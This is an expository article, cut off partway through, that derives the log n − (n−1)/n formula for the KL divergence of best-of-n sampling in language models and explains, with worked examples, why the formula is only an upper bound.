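# The log n − (n−1)/n formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, and its corrections

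## Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring function grades them, and the user sees only the one with the highest grade. This selection changes how often each answer appears. Researchers usually measure the size of that change with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and for best-of-n sampling they commonly take its value from the formula log n − (n−1)/n.

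### The procedure

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on everything before it. Given a prompt, such as a question or instruction, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. This distribution is called the base policy, or in some papers the reference policy, and is written π_ref. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Best-of-n sampling also needs a reward function, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Often this is a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer. It can also be a program that checks whether an answer is right.

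*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) sets the method out as a short algorithm, which runs as follows:

1. Take a prompt.
2. Draw n responses to it from the base policy, each independently of the others.
3. Ask the reward function for a score for each response.
4. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

With n = 1 there is nothing to choose between, and the output is an ordinary draw from the base policy.

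Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, use the term test-time alignment for the wider family of methods that leave the base policy fixed and use extra computation during generation. Selection does change the distribution of the text the user receives. A response that the base policy writes once in a thousand attempts will appear more often than that if it scores well, and almost never if it scores badly. The best-of-n policy, π^(n), is the distribution of the selected response, which is also how *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) defines it. Each run of the procedure uses n draws from the base policy to produce one draw from π^(n).

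Best-of-n sampling is crude and takes a lot of compute, but it works well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used n as high as 2048 when testing reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one.

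### KL divergence

Take two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of responses. The textbook definition, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it, is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. For each response one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, then averages those logarithms, weighting each response by how often P produces it. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

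A case with two outcomes is small enough to do by hand. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and originally says "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. Someone then alters it, by whatever means, so that the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. With P as the altered distribution and Q as the original,

If P assigns probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to two outcomes, and Q assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, then KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats.

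The second term is negative because "no" became rarer. Swapping P and Q gives 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or 0.311 nats. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people in the field talk about it as one.

QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures*, a lecture from an online economics course, follows Kullback and Leibler in treating the log ratio as the information that a single draw provides for telling two distributions apart. At a divergence of 0.226 nats, an observer who sees answers from the altered model gains that much evidence per answer on average, so it takes about 13 answers for the expected evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the model is the altered one. OpenAI notes that if one keeps drawing until a response falls inside a chosen subset, the divergence of the result from the original distribution is minus the log of the subset's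 probability. A subset that the base policy hits once in 100 draws therefore gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, and one that it hits about once in 22,000 draws gives 10 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the relevant divergence is KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref), where π^(n) is the best-of-n policy and π_ref is the base policy. It averages the log ratio of the two policies over responses from π^(n), which are the ones users receive. This log ratio is always finite because best-of-n sampling only selects from responses the base policy generates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises the same divergence, with the trained policy in place of π^(n), so researchers can compare the two methods on one scale.

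The definition applies to one prompt at a time. Researchers average the divergence over a set of prompts to get a single figure for a model, but the average doesn't show how much the divergence varies between prompts. An average of 1.6 nats could come from two prompts at 1.6 each, or from one at 0.1 and another at 3.1. The figure also covers the whole response, whereas some studies of fine-tuning report an average per token, which is much smaller for the same shift in distribution.

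### What the number is for

A reward function only approximates what people want, so optimising hard against it can produce bad responses that score well. Researchers therefore plot reward against KL divergence from the base policy and prefer the method that gains more reward at the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used such curves to find where further optimisation starts to make responses worse. Stiennon and colleagues penalised KL divergence during training to keep the policy from producing summaries unlike those their reward model was trained on, and to discourage it from collapsing onto a single style of answer.

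Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the base policy's capabilities are largely preserved. This implication is an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed.

KL divergence measures how much probability has moved, regardless of which answers gained it. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. For example, suppose the base policy gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time and an altered policy does so 10% of the time, with the relative odds inside each class of answer unchanged. The divergence is 0.1 × log 10 + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.99), or 0.14 nats, which is less than in the yes-or-no example above, even though dangerous answers have become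 ten times as likely.

The best experimental support for the assumption comes from *RL's Razor* (2025), which reports that the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets of its earlier abilities. On a toy problem with handwritten digits, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve of forgetting against divergence. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested for the same pattern in two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and found it only in part. On the KUP dataset, forgetting correlated moderately with divergence. On BioASQ, the correlation between divergence and forgetting on an instruction-following test was often negative. Each of these correlations rests on six data points, so the results give more reason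 to doubt the pattern than to infer the opposite one.

Both studies concern models whose weights changed, so they are indirect evidence about best-of-n sampling, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Turning selection off restores the model's original behaviour, but while it is on, some kinds of answer can disappear from the output. For instance, a reward function that favours brevity will filter out long answers that the model can still write.

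### Why researchers use a formula

The KL divergence of a fine-tuned model is easy to estimate by sampling responses from it, computing each response's probability under both the fine-tuned and original models, and averaging the log ratios. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) did this for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, using 2,000 texts of 64 tokens each. For the best-of-64 system in the same comparison, it used the formula log n − (n−1)/n instead of sampling, which gave 3.17.

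The reason is that half of the ratio is missing. The base policy's probability for a response is available, since the network computes it token by token. No network computes the probability under π^(n). That depends on the reward rank of the response: how much of the base policy's probability lies on responses that score lower, and how much on responses that score higher. When no two responses tie, Beirami and colleagues give it as

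π^(n)(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the probability that a single base draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all n draws score at or below y. The second takes away the cases in which all of them fall below it, so that y itself never appeared.

The probability that best-of-n sampling returns a response depends strongly on the response's rank as well as its base probability. Suppose the base policy generates a response with probability 0.001, and let n = 16. If the response has the highest score, the best-of-16 policy returns it 1.6% of the time, nearly sixteen times as often as the base policy does. If it is in the middle of the ranking, with F(y) = 0.5, the best-of-16 policy returns it about once in two million runs.

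Computing the rank exactly would require scoring every possible response, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) needs the same quantity for a training objective and estimates it from random samples. The logarithm of this estimate is biased, but the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows. Small errors in the estimate matter more when n is large, because large n raises F(y) to a high power. With n = 1000, mistaking an F(y) of 0.999 for 0.998 makes the response look about 2.7 times less likely than it is. A thousand more samples are too few to tell which value is right, because perhaps one or two of them would outscore y.

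The log n formula avoids all of this. The prompt, the reward function and the model do not appear in it, and n alone fixes the answer:

| n | log n | (n−1)/n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 1000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 8.21 |

Once n is large, each doubling of the number of draws adds only about 0.69 nats, so moving far from the base policy by selection alone takes a very large number of draws. Gao and colleagues went to n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats. The formula is still in common use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call it the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate" and apply it up to n = 8,192, where it gives 8.01 nats.

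For years, papers treated the formula log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far smaller.

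## Where the formula comes from

The formula log n − (n−1)/n gives the exact KL divergence for an idealised model whose rewards vary continuously, so that two independent draws never get the same score. The proof uses one change of variable and one integral, and applies to each prompt separately.

### Replacing rewards with quantiles

The reward of a single response drawn from the base policy means little by itself, because one reward model may range from −10 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, and typical scores differ between prompts. The derivation therefore replaces each reward with its quantile, F(y) from the previous section. A response with F(y) = 0.7 scores at least as well as 70% of base draws.

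If the reward distribution is continuous, the quantile of a base draw is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, whatever the distribution's shape. The quantile is 0.7 or less when the reward is at or below the 70th percentile, which is true of 70% of draws, and the same reasoning applies to every other number between 0 and 1. Continuity is necessary because if half of all draws had the same reward, the quantile would jump by 0.5 at that reward and never take the values in between.

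Ranking responses by quantile gives the same order as ranking them by reward, so best-of-n sampling picks the same response either way. Stiennon and colleagues consider it a benefit of the method that transforming the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the output.

### The largest of n uniform numbers

After this change of variable, best-of-n sampling amounts to drawing n independent uniform numbers and keeping the largest. Call the largest V. It is at most v exactly when all n numbers are at most v. Each of them meets that condition with probability v, so

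P(V ≤ v) = v^n.

Differentiating gives the density of V, n v^(n−1). With n = 1 the density is 1 everywhere, so V is uniform. With n = 16 the density is concentrated near 1, and V exceeds 0.9 with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. The mean of V is n/(n+1), which is also the probability that the selected response beats a fresh draw from the base policy.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives an example in which a toy model outputs a number y drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The reward increases with y, so each response equals its own reward quantile. The base density is 1 and the best-of-n density is n y^(n−1).

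For a general model with continuous rewards, the corresponding density appears in Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*:

π^(n)(y) = n F(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y).

Any of the n draws could be the winner, which accounts for the factor n. The other n−1 draws must all score lower, and they do so with probability F(y)^(n−1). Dividing by π_ref(y) leaves n F(y)^(n−1), the ratio whose logarithm the KL divergence averages. For n = 16 it behaves as follows:

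| Quantile of the response | Density under best-of-16, relative to the base policy | Log of the ratio, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0005 | −7.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.57 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| 0.99 | 13.8 | 2.62 |
| 1.00 | 16 | 2.77 |

Selection makes a response more common only if its quantile is above about 0.83. Responses from the middle of the ranking become far rarer, but they contribute almost nothing to the divergence, because the divergence averages over the responses that best-of-n sampling returns, and those rarely come from the middle.

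### The integral

The ratio depends on a response only through its quantile. Averaging its logarithm over responses from the best-of-n policy is therefore the same as averaging over V:

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = ∫ n v^(n−1) log( n v^(n−1) ) dv, with v running from 0 to 1.

The logarithm splits into two terms, log n + (n−1) log v. The first is a constant, and the density n v^(n−1) integrates to 1, so it contributes log n. The second contributes

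(n−1) ∫ n v^(n−1) log v dv.

Integration by parts deals with this, since n v^(n−1) is the derivative of v^n:

∫ n v^(n−1) log v dv = [v^n log v] − ∫ v^n × (1/v) dv = 0 − ∫ v^(n−1) dv = −1/n.

The bracket vanishes at both ends. At v = 1 the logarithm is zero, and as v approaches 0 the power v^n shrinks faster than log v grows. Multiplying −1/n by n−1 gives −(n−1)/n, and so

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n−1)/n.

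The log n term is what the divergence would be if the selected response always ranked at the very top, where the ratio is n. The response usually falls a little short of the top. The ratio contains n−1 factors of the response's quantile, and the logarithm of that quantile averages −1/n, so the shortfall subtracts (n−1)/n from the divergence. This deduction approaches one nat as n grows but never reaches it.

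### Why only n appears

The reward function affects the calculation only through how it ranks the responses, and a response drawn from the base policy is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. Two reward functions can therefore disagree completely and still produce the same divergence. At n = 16, a reward function that prefers short answers and one that prefers long answers both give a divergence of 1.84 nats from the base policy. A reward model that assigns every response a fixed but arbitrary score would give the same value.

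The formula doesn't depend on the base policy for the same reason. As long as the rewards are continuous, their quantiles are uniformly distributed, whether the model's answers vary widely or keep close to a single style. Every prompt therefore gives the same KL divergence, and averaging over prompts doesn't change it.

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning with a KL constraint depends on the size of the rewards. Its optimal policy multiplies the base policy by a factor proportional to exp(β × reward), where β sets the strength of the optimisation. The best-of-n factor, n F(y)^(n−1), is proportional to exp((n−1) × log F(y)), so best-of-n sampling is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the quantile as the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for a single-step output with distinct rewards, the two methods give identical policies only if the distribution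 function of the reward rises exponentially up to a maximum value. Otherwise the policies differ, even when n and β are set to give the same divergence.

### The ceiling log n

The quantile F(y) is at most 1, so the ratio n F(y)^(n−1) is at most n, and its logarithm is at most log n for every response. Averaging over responses gives the cruder bound KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n, which is larger than log n − (n−1)/n by (n−1)/n.

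The cruder bound needs hardly any assumptions. The procedure can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produced it. The probability of that is at most n times the response's probability under the base policy, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The proof doesn't use rewards, so it covers tied scores and any way of choosing among the draws. It also covers discrete responses and draws that aren't independent.

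OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law mentions log n as the natural first guess for the divergence, because best-of-n sampling roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. Drawing until a response lands in the top 1/n would give a divergence of exactly log n. Best-of-n sampling is less strict because it keeps the best of n draws even if none of them lands in the top 1/n. With n = 16, this happens about 36% of the time, and the divergence is 1.84 nats, compared with log 16 ≈ 2.77.

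The difference matters when someone chooses n to fit a limit on the KL divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the ceiling, log n, and so set n to the exponential of the permitted divergence. For a limit of 5 nats that gives n = 148, whereas the log n − (n−1)/n formula would allow n = 402, nearly e times as many draws.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the n draws are independent and come from the base policy. Without independence, the distribution function of the maximum is no longer v^n. In the extreme case, if a faulty sampler returned n copies of one response, selection would have no effect and the divergence would be zero. The base policy must also be the distribution the sampler uses. If the sampler draws at a reduced temperature, which shifts probability towards the model's more likely tokens, the formula gives the divergence from the reduced-temperature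 distribution, not from the model's ordinary one.

Second, the procedure must return the true maximum of a fixed score. Variants that choose one of the n draws at random, with higher probability for higher rewards, have a different density and need a separate calculation. The argument also fails if the reward function can give the same response different scores. If every score were a fresh random number unrelated to the response, the winner would be an ordinary draw from the base model for any n.

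The last assumption is that the reward distribution is continuous, meaning that no single reward value has positive probability. This also rules out any response with positive probability, since its reward would be at least as probable as the response itself. Ruling out such responses is not enough, however, because responses could form a continuum and still earn only the scores "pass" and "fail". The quantiles would then take only two values, and the first step of the derivation would fail.

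Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same result using exponential variables. The paper's conditions for exact equality are that the set of responses is infinite, the reward function never gives two responses the same score, and the reward's distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the derivation above allows different responses to share a reward as long as each reward value has probability zero.

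A correctly built sampler can meet the first two assumptions, but language models always break the third. Their responses are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they can be numbered in a list, and at least one must have nonzero probability for the total to be 1. Gui and colleagues acknowledge this and call continuity a mild assumption in practice, given how many responses are possible. They have in mind prompts that draw diverse answers with no dominant one. The assumption is reasonable for a request to write a story, but much less so for a yes-or-no question, where a single short answer may hold most of the probability.

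### The first appearances

Beirami and colleagues list six works that give the log n formula as the exact divergence. The earliest is the September 2020 summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues, which gives the formula in an appendix footnote.

The appendix compares best-of-n sampling with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm the team used, as ways of optimising summaries against a reward model. Human labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality at the same average reward, but Stiennon and colleagues observe that the PPO policy was farther from the supervised baseline in KL divergence. This comparison requires the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, which they say in a footnote can be calculated "analytically" as log n − (n−1)/n. They give no derivation or source for the formula and state no condition about continuity or ties. A reader would take it as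 true of the summarization model, whose outputs are strings of fewer than 48 tokens.

A fuller statement of the formula appeared in April 2022 in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao published on OpenAI's website. It uses the divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place, and calls log n − (n−1)/n the "exact answer", a refinement of the rough guess log n. Unlike the 2020 footnote, it says the formula holds as long as there are "no point masses", meaning no single outcomes with positive probability. Its real-life example is WebGPT, a language model whose distribution over answers consists entirely of point masses, but the main text does not comment on the mismatch. Later that year, Gao and colleagues, including Hilton, computed the divergence from n alone in their study of reward models.

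Beirami and colleagues write that the derivation in Hilton and Gao's post leaves an assumption implicit. That is only partly fair, since the post states the continuity condition in words. Beirami and colleagues mean the further assumption, needed to apply the formula to a real language model, that each response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. Hilton and Gao say when the formula is exact, but they don't say how wrong it becomes for a model that fails their condition.

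## Why the formula is only an upper bound

A model with two possible outputs is enough to show that log n − (n−1)/n is not the exact divergence in general. Beirami and colleagues give this example near the start of their paper, which first appeared in January 2024 and then at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### Two equally likely outputs

The model outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the reward function prefers 1. Best-of-n sampling returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which happens with probability 2^(−n). Otherwise it returns 1. The KL divergence from the base policy is therefore

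KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = log 2 − h(2^(−n)),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a two-way outcome is. The log 2 comes from dividing each probability by 1/2 inside the logarithm. Binary entropy is log 2 for a fair coin and approaches zero as one outcome becomes certain.

| n | Probability of returning 0 | True KL divergence, in nats | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats |
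|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 1000 | practically 0 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

The formula is already 48% too high at n = 2. At n = 5 it gives 0.809 nats, more than any method of selection or training could produce with this model. The largest possible divergence from a fair coin is log 2, or 0.693 nats, which a policy reaches by always outputting 1. The best-of-n policy almost always outputs 1 by n = 16, so more draws barely change its divergence, while the formula keeps rising with log n.

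As in the two-output example, the formula is too high for every model with a finite list of responses whenever n is at least 2. Proving this requires the exact probability of each response under the best-of-n policy.

### The exact probability of a response

Beirami and colleagues derive this probability by assuming that the model has finitely many possible responses to a given prompt and that no two of them have the same reward.

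We can arrange the responses from lowest to highest reward along the line from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as long as its base probability. The response y then occupies the interval from F⁻(y) to F(y), where F⁻(y) is the probability that a base draw scores below y and F(y) is the probability that it scores no higher than y. A uniform random number lands in this interval with probability F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_ref(y), so drawing such a number and taking the response whose interval contains it is a way of sampling from the base policy.

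As in the continuous case, best-of-n sampling keeps the largest of n uniform numbers, which is at most v with probability v^n. Because the responses are in order of reward, that number always falls in the interval of the winning response. It falls between F⁻(y) and F(y) with probability

π^(n)(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

For example, Beirami and colleagues use a model elsewhere in their paper that has three responses, with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Its intervals run from 0 to 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.9, and from 0.9 to 1. With n = 4, the best-of-n probabilities are 0.3^4 = 0.008 for the worst response, 0.9^4 − 0.3^4 = 0.648 for the middle one and 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.344 for the best. The KL divergence is therefore 0.445 nats, compared with 0.636 from the formula.

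The expression holds only if rewards are unique. If a model had only two responses and they tied, both would have F = 1 and F⁻ = 0, so the expression would give each probability 1. The assumption of finitely many responses matters less, because the derivation uses it only to list the responses in order. With an infinite list, the intervals still don't overlap and their lengths still add up to 1.

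The formula doesn't require n to be a whole number. Beirami and colleagues extend it to any real n of at least 1. They note that methods for training a model to imitate the best-of-n policy use this extension, even though it isn't obvious how to draw a sample when n is, for example, 2.5.

### How merging quantiles loses divergence

Theorem 3.1 of Beirami and colleagues states that, for every prompt and every n,

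KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

Since the inequality holds for each prompt, it also holds for an average over prompts.

The integral that produced the formula is the KL divergence of the winning quantile, the largest of n uniform numbers, from a single uniform number. It equals log n − (n−1)/n for every model. But in a real model, each response corresponds to a whole interval of quantiles. In the three-response model, for example, winning quantiles of 0.4 and 0.8 both return the middle response, so the user can't tell the two runs apart. Merging quantiles in this way removes some of the divergence, and the proof calculates how much.

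Consider a response whose interval runs from a to b. The winning quantile falls in the interval with probability b^n − a^n, and a single base quantile does so with probability b − a. Inside the interval, their densities are

p_v(w) = n w^(n−1) / (b^n − a^n) for the winning quantile, and

p_u(w) = 1 / (b − a) for the base quantile.

The density of the winning quantile relative to the base quantile is n w^(n−1), and it splits into two factors:

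n w^(n−1) = [(b^n − a^n) / (b − a)] × [p_v(w) / p_u(w)].

The factor on the left compares how often the two policies return this response. The factor on the right compares where in the interval the quantile falls. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and integrating over the interval with weight n w^(n−1) gives

Integrating over w from a to b gives ∫ n w^(n−1) log( n w^(n−1) ) dw = (b^n − a^n) log( (b^n − a^n) / (b − a) ) + (b^n − a^n) KL(p_v ‖ p_u).

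On the right-hand side, the term with the logarithm is exactly what this response contributes to the true KL divergence. The remaining term cannot be negative, because no KL divergence is. Adding up the equations for all the responses joins the integrals into one integral from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n−1)/n. Therefore

log n − (n−1)/n = KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) + Σ π^(n)(y) × KL(p_v ‖ p_u),

where p_v and p_u are the densities inside the interval of y. The sum on the right is the gap between the formula and the true divergence. It is an average, weighted by how often best-of-n sampling returns each response, of the divergence hidden inside that response's interval.

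Beirami and colleagues write a single term of the sum as g_n(a, b) and calculate it in closed form. With s = b − a for the response's base probability and t = b^n − a^n for its best-of-n probability, the result is

g_n(a, b) = t × [ log(n s / t) − (n−1)/n ] + (n−1) × [ b^n log b − a^n log a ].

For the three-response model with n = 4, the terms are as follows:

| Response | Interval | Best-of-4 probability | Divergence inside the interval | Contribution to the gap |
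|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 to 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.636 | 0.0052 |
| Middle | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.284 | 0.1843 |
| Best | 0.9 to 1 | 0.344 | 0.004 | 0.0014 |

The contributions add up to 0.191 nats, the difference between 0.636 and 0.445. Nearly all of it comes from the middle response, whose interval is wide and contains the winning quantile in most runs. The density of the winning quantile is 27 times as high at the top of that interval as at the bottom, but every point in the interval gives the same response. The worst response has a larger divergence inside its interval but contributes little because it hardly ever wins. The density rises by only 37% across the best response's narrow interval, so merging the points there loses little divergence.

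The same calculation explains the fair coin result. With n = 1000, the winning quantile is almost always above 0.99, but every quantile between 0.5 and 1 gives output 1. The concentration near the top of that interval accounts for 5.22 of the formula's 5.91 nats and has no effect on the output.

The identity also shows that the inequality is strict for any model with a finite list of responses when n is at least 2, though the gap may be tiny. The density n w^(n−1) rises across every interval, so p_v is never uniform and every term of the sum is positive.

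### The data-processing inequality

The calculation above applies the chain rule for KL divergence to the response and the winning quantile. Under this rule, the divergence of a pair of random quantities equals the divergence of one quantity plus the average divergence of the other given the first.

The data-processing inequality follows from the chain rule. Suppose that X is drawn from either P or Q, and that a map, possibly random, turns X into Z in the same way in both cases. Then the divergence between the two distributions of Z is at most the divergence between P and Q.

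This follows from applying the chain rule to the pair (X, Z) in both orders. If we start with X, the divergence of the pair equals the divergence of X, because Z has the same distribution given X in both cases. If we start with Z, it equals the divergence of Z plus the average divergence of X given Z, which cannot be negative. The divergence of Z is therefore no larger than that of X.

An observer who sees only Z cannot tell P from Q more easily than one who sees X, because anyone who sees X can apply the map to get Z. If the map treated draws from P and Q differently, it could add evidence about which distribution a draw came from, and the inequality could fail.

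Both results are standard and have computer-checked proofs. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) reports that the TestingLowerBounds project proved the chain rule for KL divergence, and the data-processing inequality for a wider class of divergences, as part of work on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics.

### Mroueh's proof

In June 2024 Mroueh published a different proof of the upper bound, based on the data-processing inequality. Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure later presented the work at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in 2026. The proof starts from exponential random variables: positive numbers E for which the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x). It goes as follows:

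1. The quantile of an exponential variable E is 1 − e^(−E), which is uniform between 0 and 1. Define T(E) as the reward at that quantile of the base policy's reward distribution. T(E) then has the same distribution as the reward of a base draw, even if only a few reward values are possible. In that case T is constant over whole ranges of E.
2. T never decreases as E grows. Applying it to n exponential variables therefore preserves their order, and the highest of n rewards has the same distribution as T applied to the largest of n exponential variables. Mroueh takes this step from a 1953 result by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi.
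3. The largest of n exponential variables is at most x with probability (1 − e^(−x))^n. Differentiating gives the density n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1) e^(−x), and a single exponential variable has density e^(−x). The ratio of the two is n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1). Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) turns the KL divergence into the integral from the previous section, so its value is log n − (n−1)/n.
4. Passing both exponential distributions through T gives the reward distributions of the best-of-n policy and the base policy. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between these reward distributions is at most log n − (n−1)/n.

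Exponential variables are a convenience here, since the substitution in step 3 turns them back into uniform numbers. Balasundaram and Rameshwar give a shorter version with uniform numbers for a model that has d equally likely responses (the fair coin is the case d = 2). They round a number between 0 and 1 up to the next multiple of 1/d. This turns a single uniform number into a draw from the base policy and the largest of n uniform numbers into a draw from the best-of-n policy, and the bound follows immediately.

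Step 4 gives a bound for rewards, but the theorem concerns responses. Mroueh offers two assumptions, either of which is enough to extend the bound to responses.

One condition is that the reward is one-to-one for each prompt, so the reward determines the response. The divergence between the response distributions then equals the divergence between the reward distributions. Beirami and colleagues use the same uniqueness condition, which Mroueh calls strong and not usually met in practice.

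The weaker alternative requires only a random map from rewards back to responses. The same map must turn a reward from the base policy into a response with the base policy's distribution, and the winning reward from best-of-n sampling into a response with the best-of-n distribution. Applying the data-processing inequality to this map extends the bound from rewards to responses.

The proof covers tied rewards. Suppose ten responses all score 0.7. Given a reward of 0.7, the map picks one of the ten in proportion to their base probabilities. This matches the best-of-n policy if the sampler breaks ties without regard to the text, for example by keeping whichever response came first. If the sampler instead keeps the shorter of two tied responses, the same map no longer works for both policies. The bound still holds, because one can make length part of the score as a tie-breaker and apply the proof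 to the new score.

The weaker assumption also doesn't limit the number of possible responses, so it covers models with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models for images. Beirami and colleagues credit Mroueh with this extension. They describe it as an application of the "strong" data-processing inequality, which is a sharper result, but the proof uses only the ordinary inequality.

### When the bound is exact

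Mroueh's conditions for equality, listed in the previous section, include a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function for the reward. This makes T one-to-one, so we can recover the exponential variable from the reward, and T loses no information.

A more precise condition is statistical sufficiency. A map is sufficient for two distributions if its output determines the ratio of their densities. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) notes that the data-processing inequality for KL divergence is an equality exactly when the map is sufficient, and credits the result to Kullback and Leibler.

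For best-of-n sampling with n ≥ 2, the density ratio is n v^(n−1), where v is the quantile. This ratio determines v, so T is sufficient only if the reward also determines v. That holds when no single reward value has positive probability. If some value has positive probability, an interval of quantiles shares that reward and the inequality is strict.

The distribution function therefore does not need to be strictly increasing. The formula would still be exact if all rewards lay between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, with none in the gap. Having infinitely many possible responses is not enough to make it exact. A language model with no length limit has infinitely many, but at least one has positive probability, so at least one reward value does too.

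The random map from rewards to responses also loses no divergence. The reward is a function of the response, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between rewards is at most the divergence between responses. Mroueh's inequality gives the reverse bound, so the two divergences are equal. All the loss therefore occurs when different quantiles share a reward, and the gap identity extends to tied rewards with one interval for each reward value instead of one for each response.

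### What each proof makes possible

Beirami and colleagues call their assumptions of finitely many possible answers and unique rewards "fairly non-restrictive", whereas Mroueh writes that they are "not a realistic setting". Finiteness is easy to defend, since any deployed system limits the length of its answers. Uniqueness depends on the reward function, and it fails completely when a program only marks answers right or wrong. For such rewards, Mroueh's version of the theorem is the one that applies directly.

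The proof by Beirami and colleagues is useful mainly because it gives the size of the gap between the formula and the true divergence. The data-processing inequality alone shows only that the true divergence is no larger than the formula, so the gap could be a thousandth of a nat or five nats. Beirami and colleagues use the function g_n to calculate the gap, and they bound it from above by estimating every term and from below by keeping only the term for the response with the highest reward.

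Mroueh's proof carries over to other divergences because it uses the data-processing inequality, which holds for a large family of them. For each one, only the integral in step 3 needs to change. Splitting the divergence into a part for the response and a part inside its interval doesn't work for every divergence, because it relies on the logarithm turning a product into a sum.

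## When the formula is accurate and when it overstates

The log n − (n−1)/n formula can overstate the true KL divergence. The size of the gap depends on how the base policy distributes probability over responses and which responses the reward function ranks highest. Beirami and colleagues prove bounds on this gap, assuming that no two responses have the same reward.

### A guarantee based on repeated responses

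Their upper bound, Theorem 3.4, uses the Rényi entropy of order 2. For a given prompt this is

H2 = −log Σ π_ref(y)².

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from the base policy give the same response, so H2 is large when repeats are rare. With L equally likely responses, the sum is 1/L and H2 is log L. The theorem states that

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) e^(−H2).

A set of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability e^(−H2). The bound is therefore four times the expected number of matching pairs.

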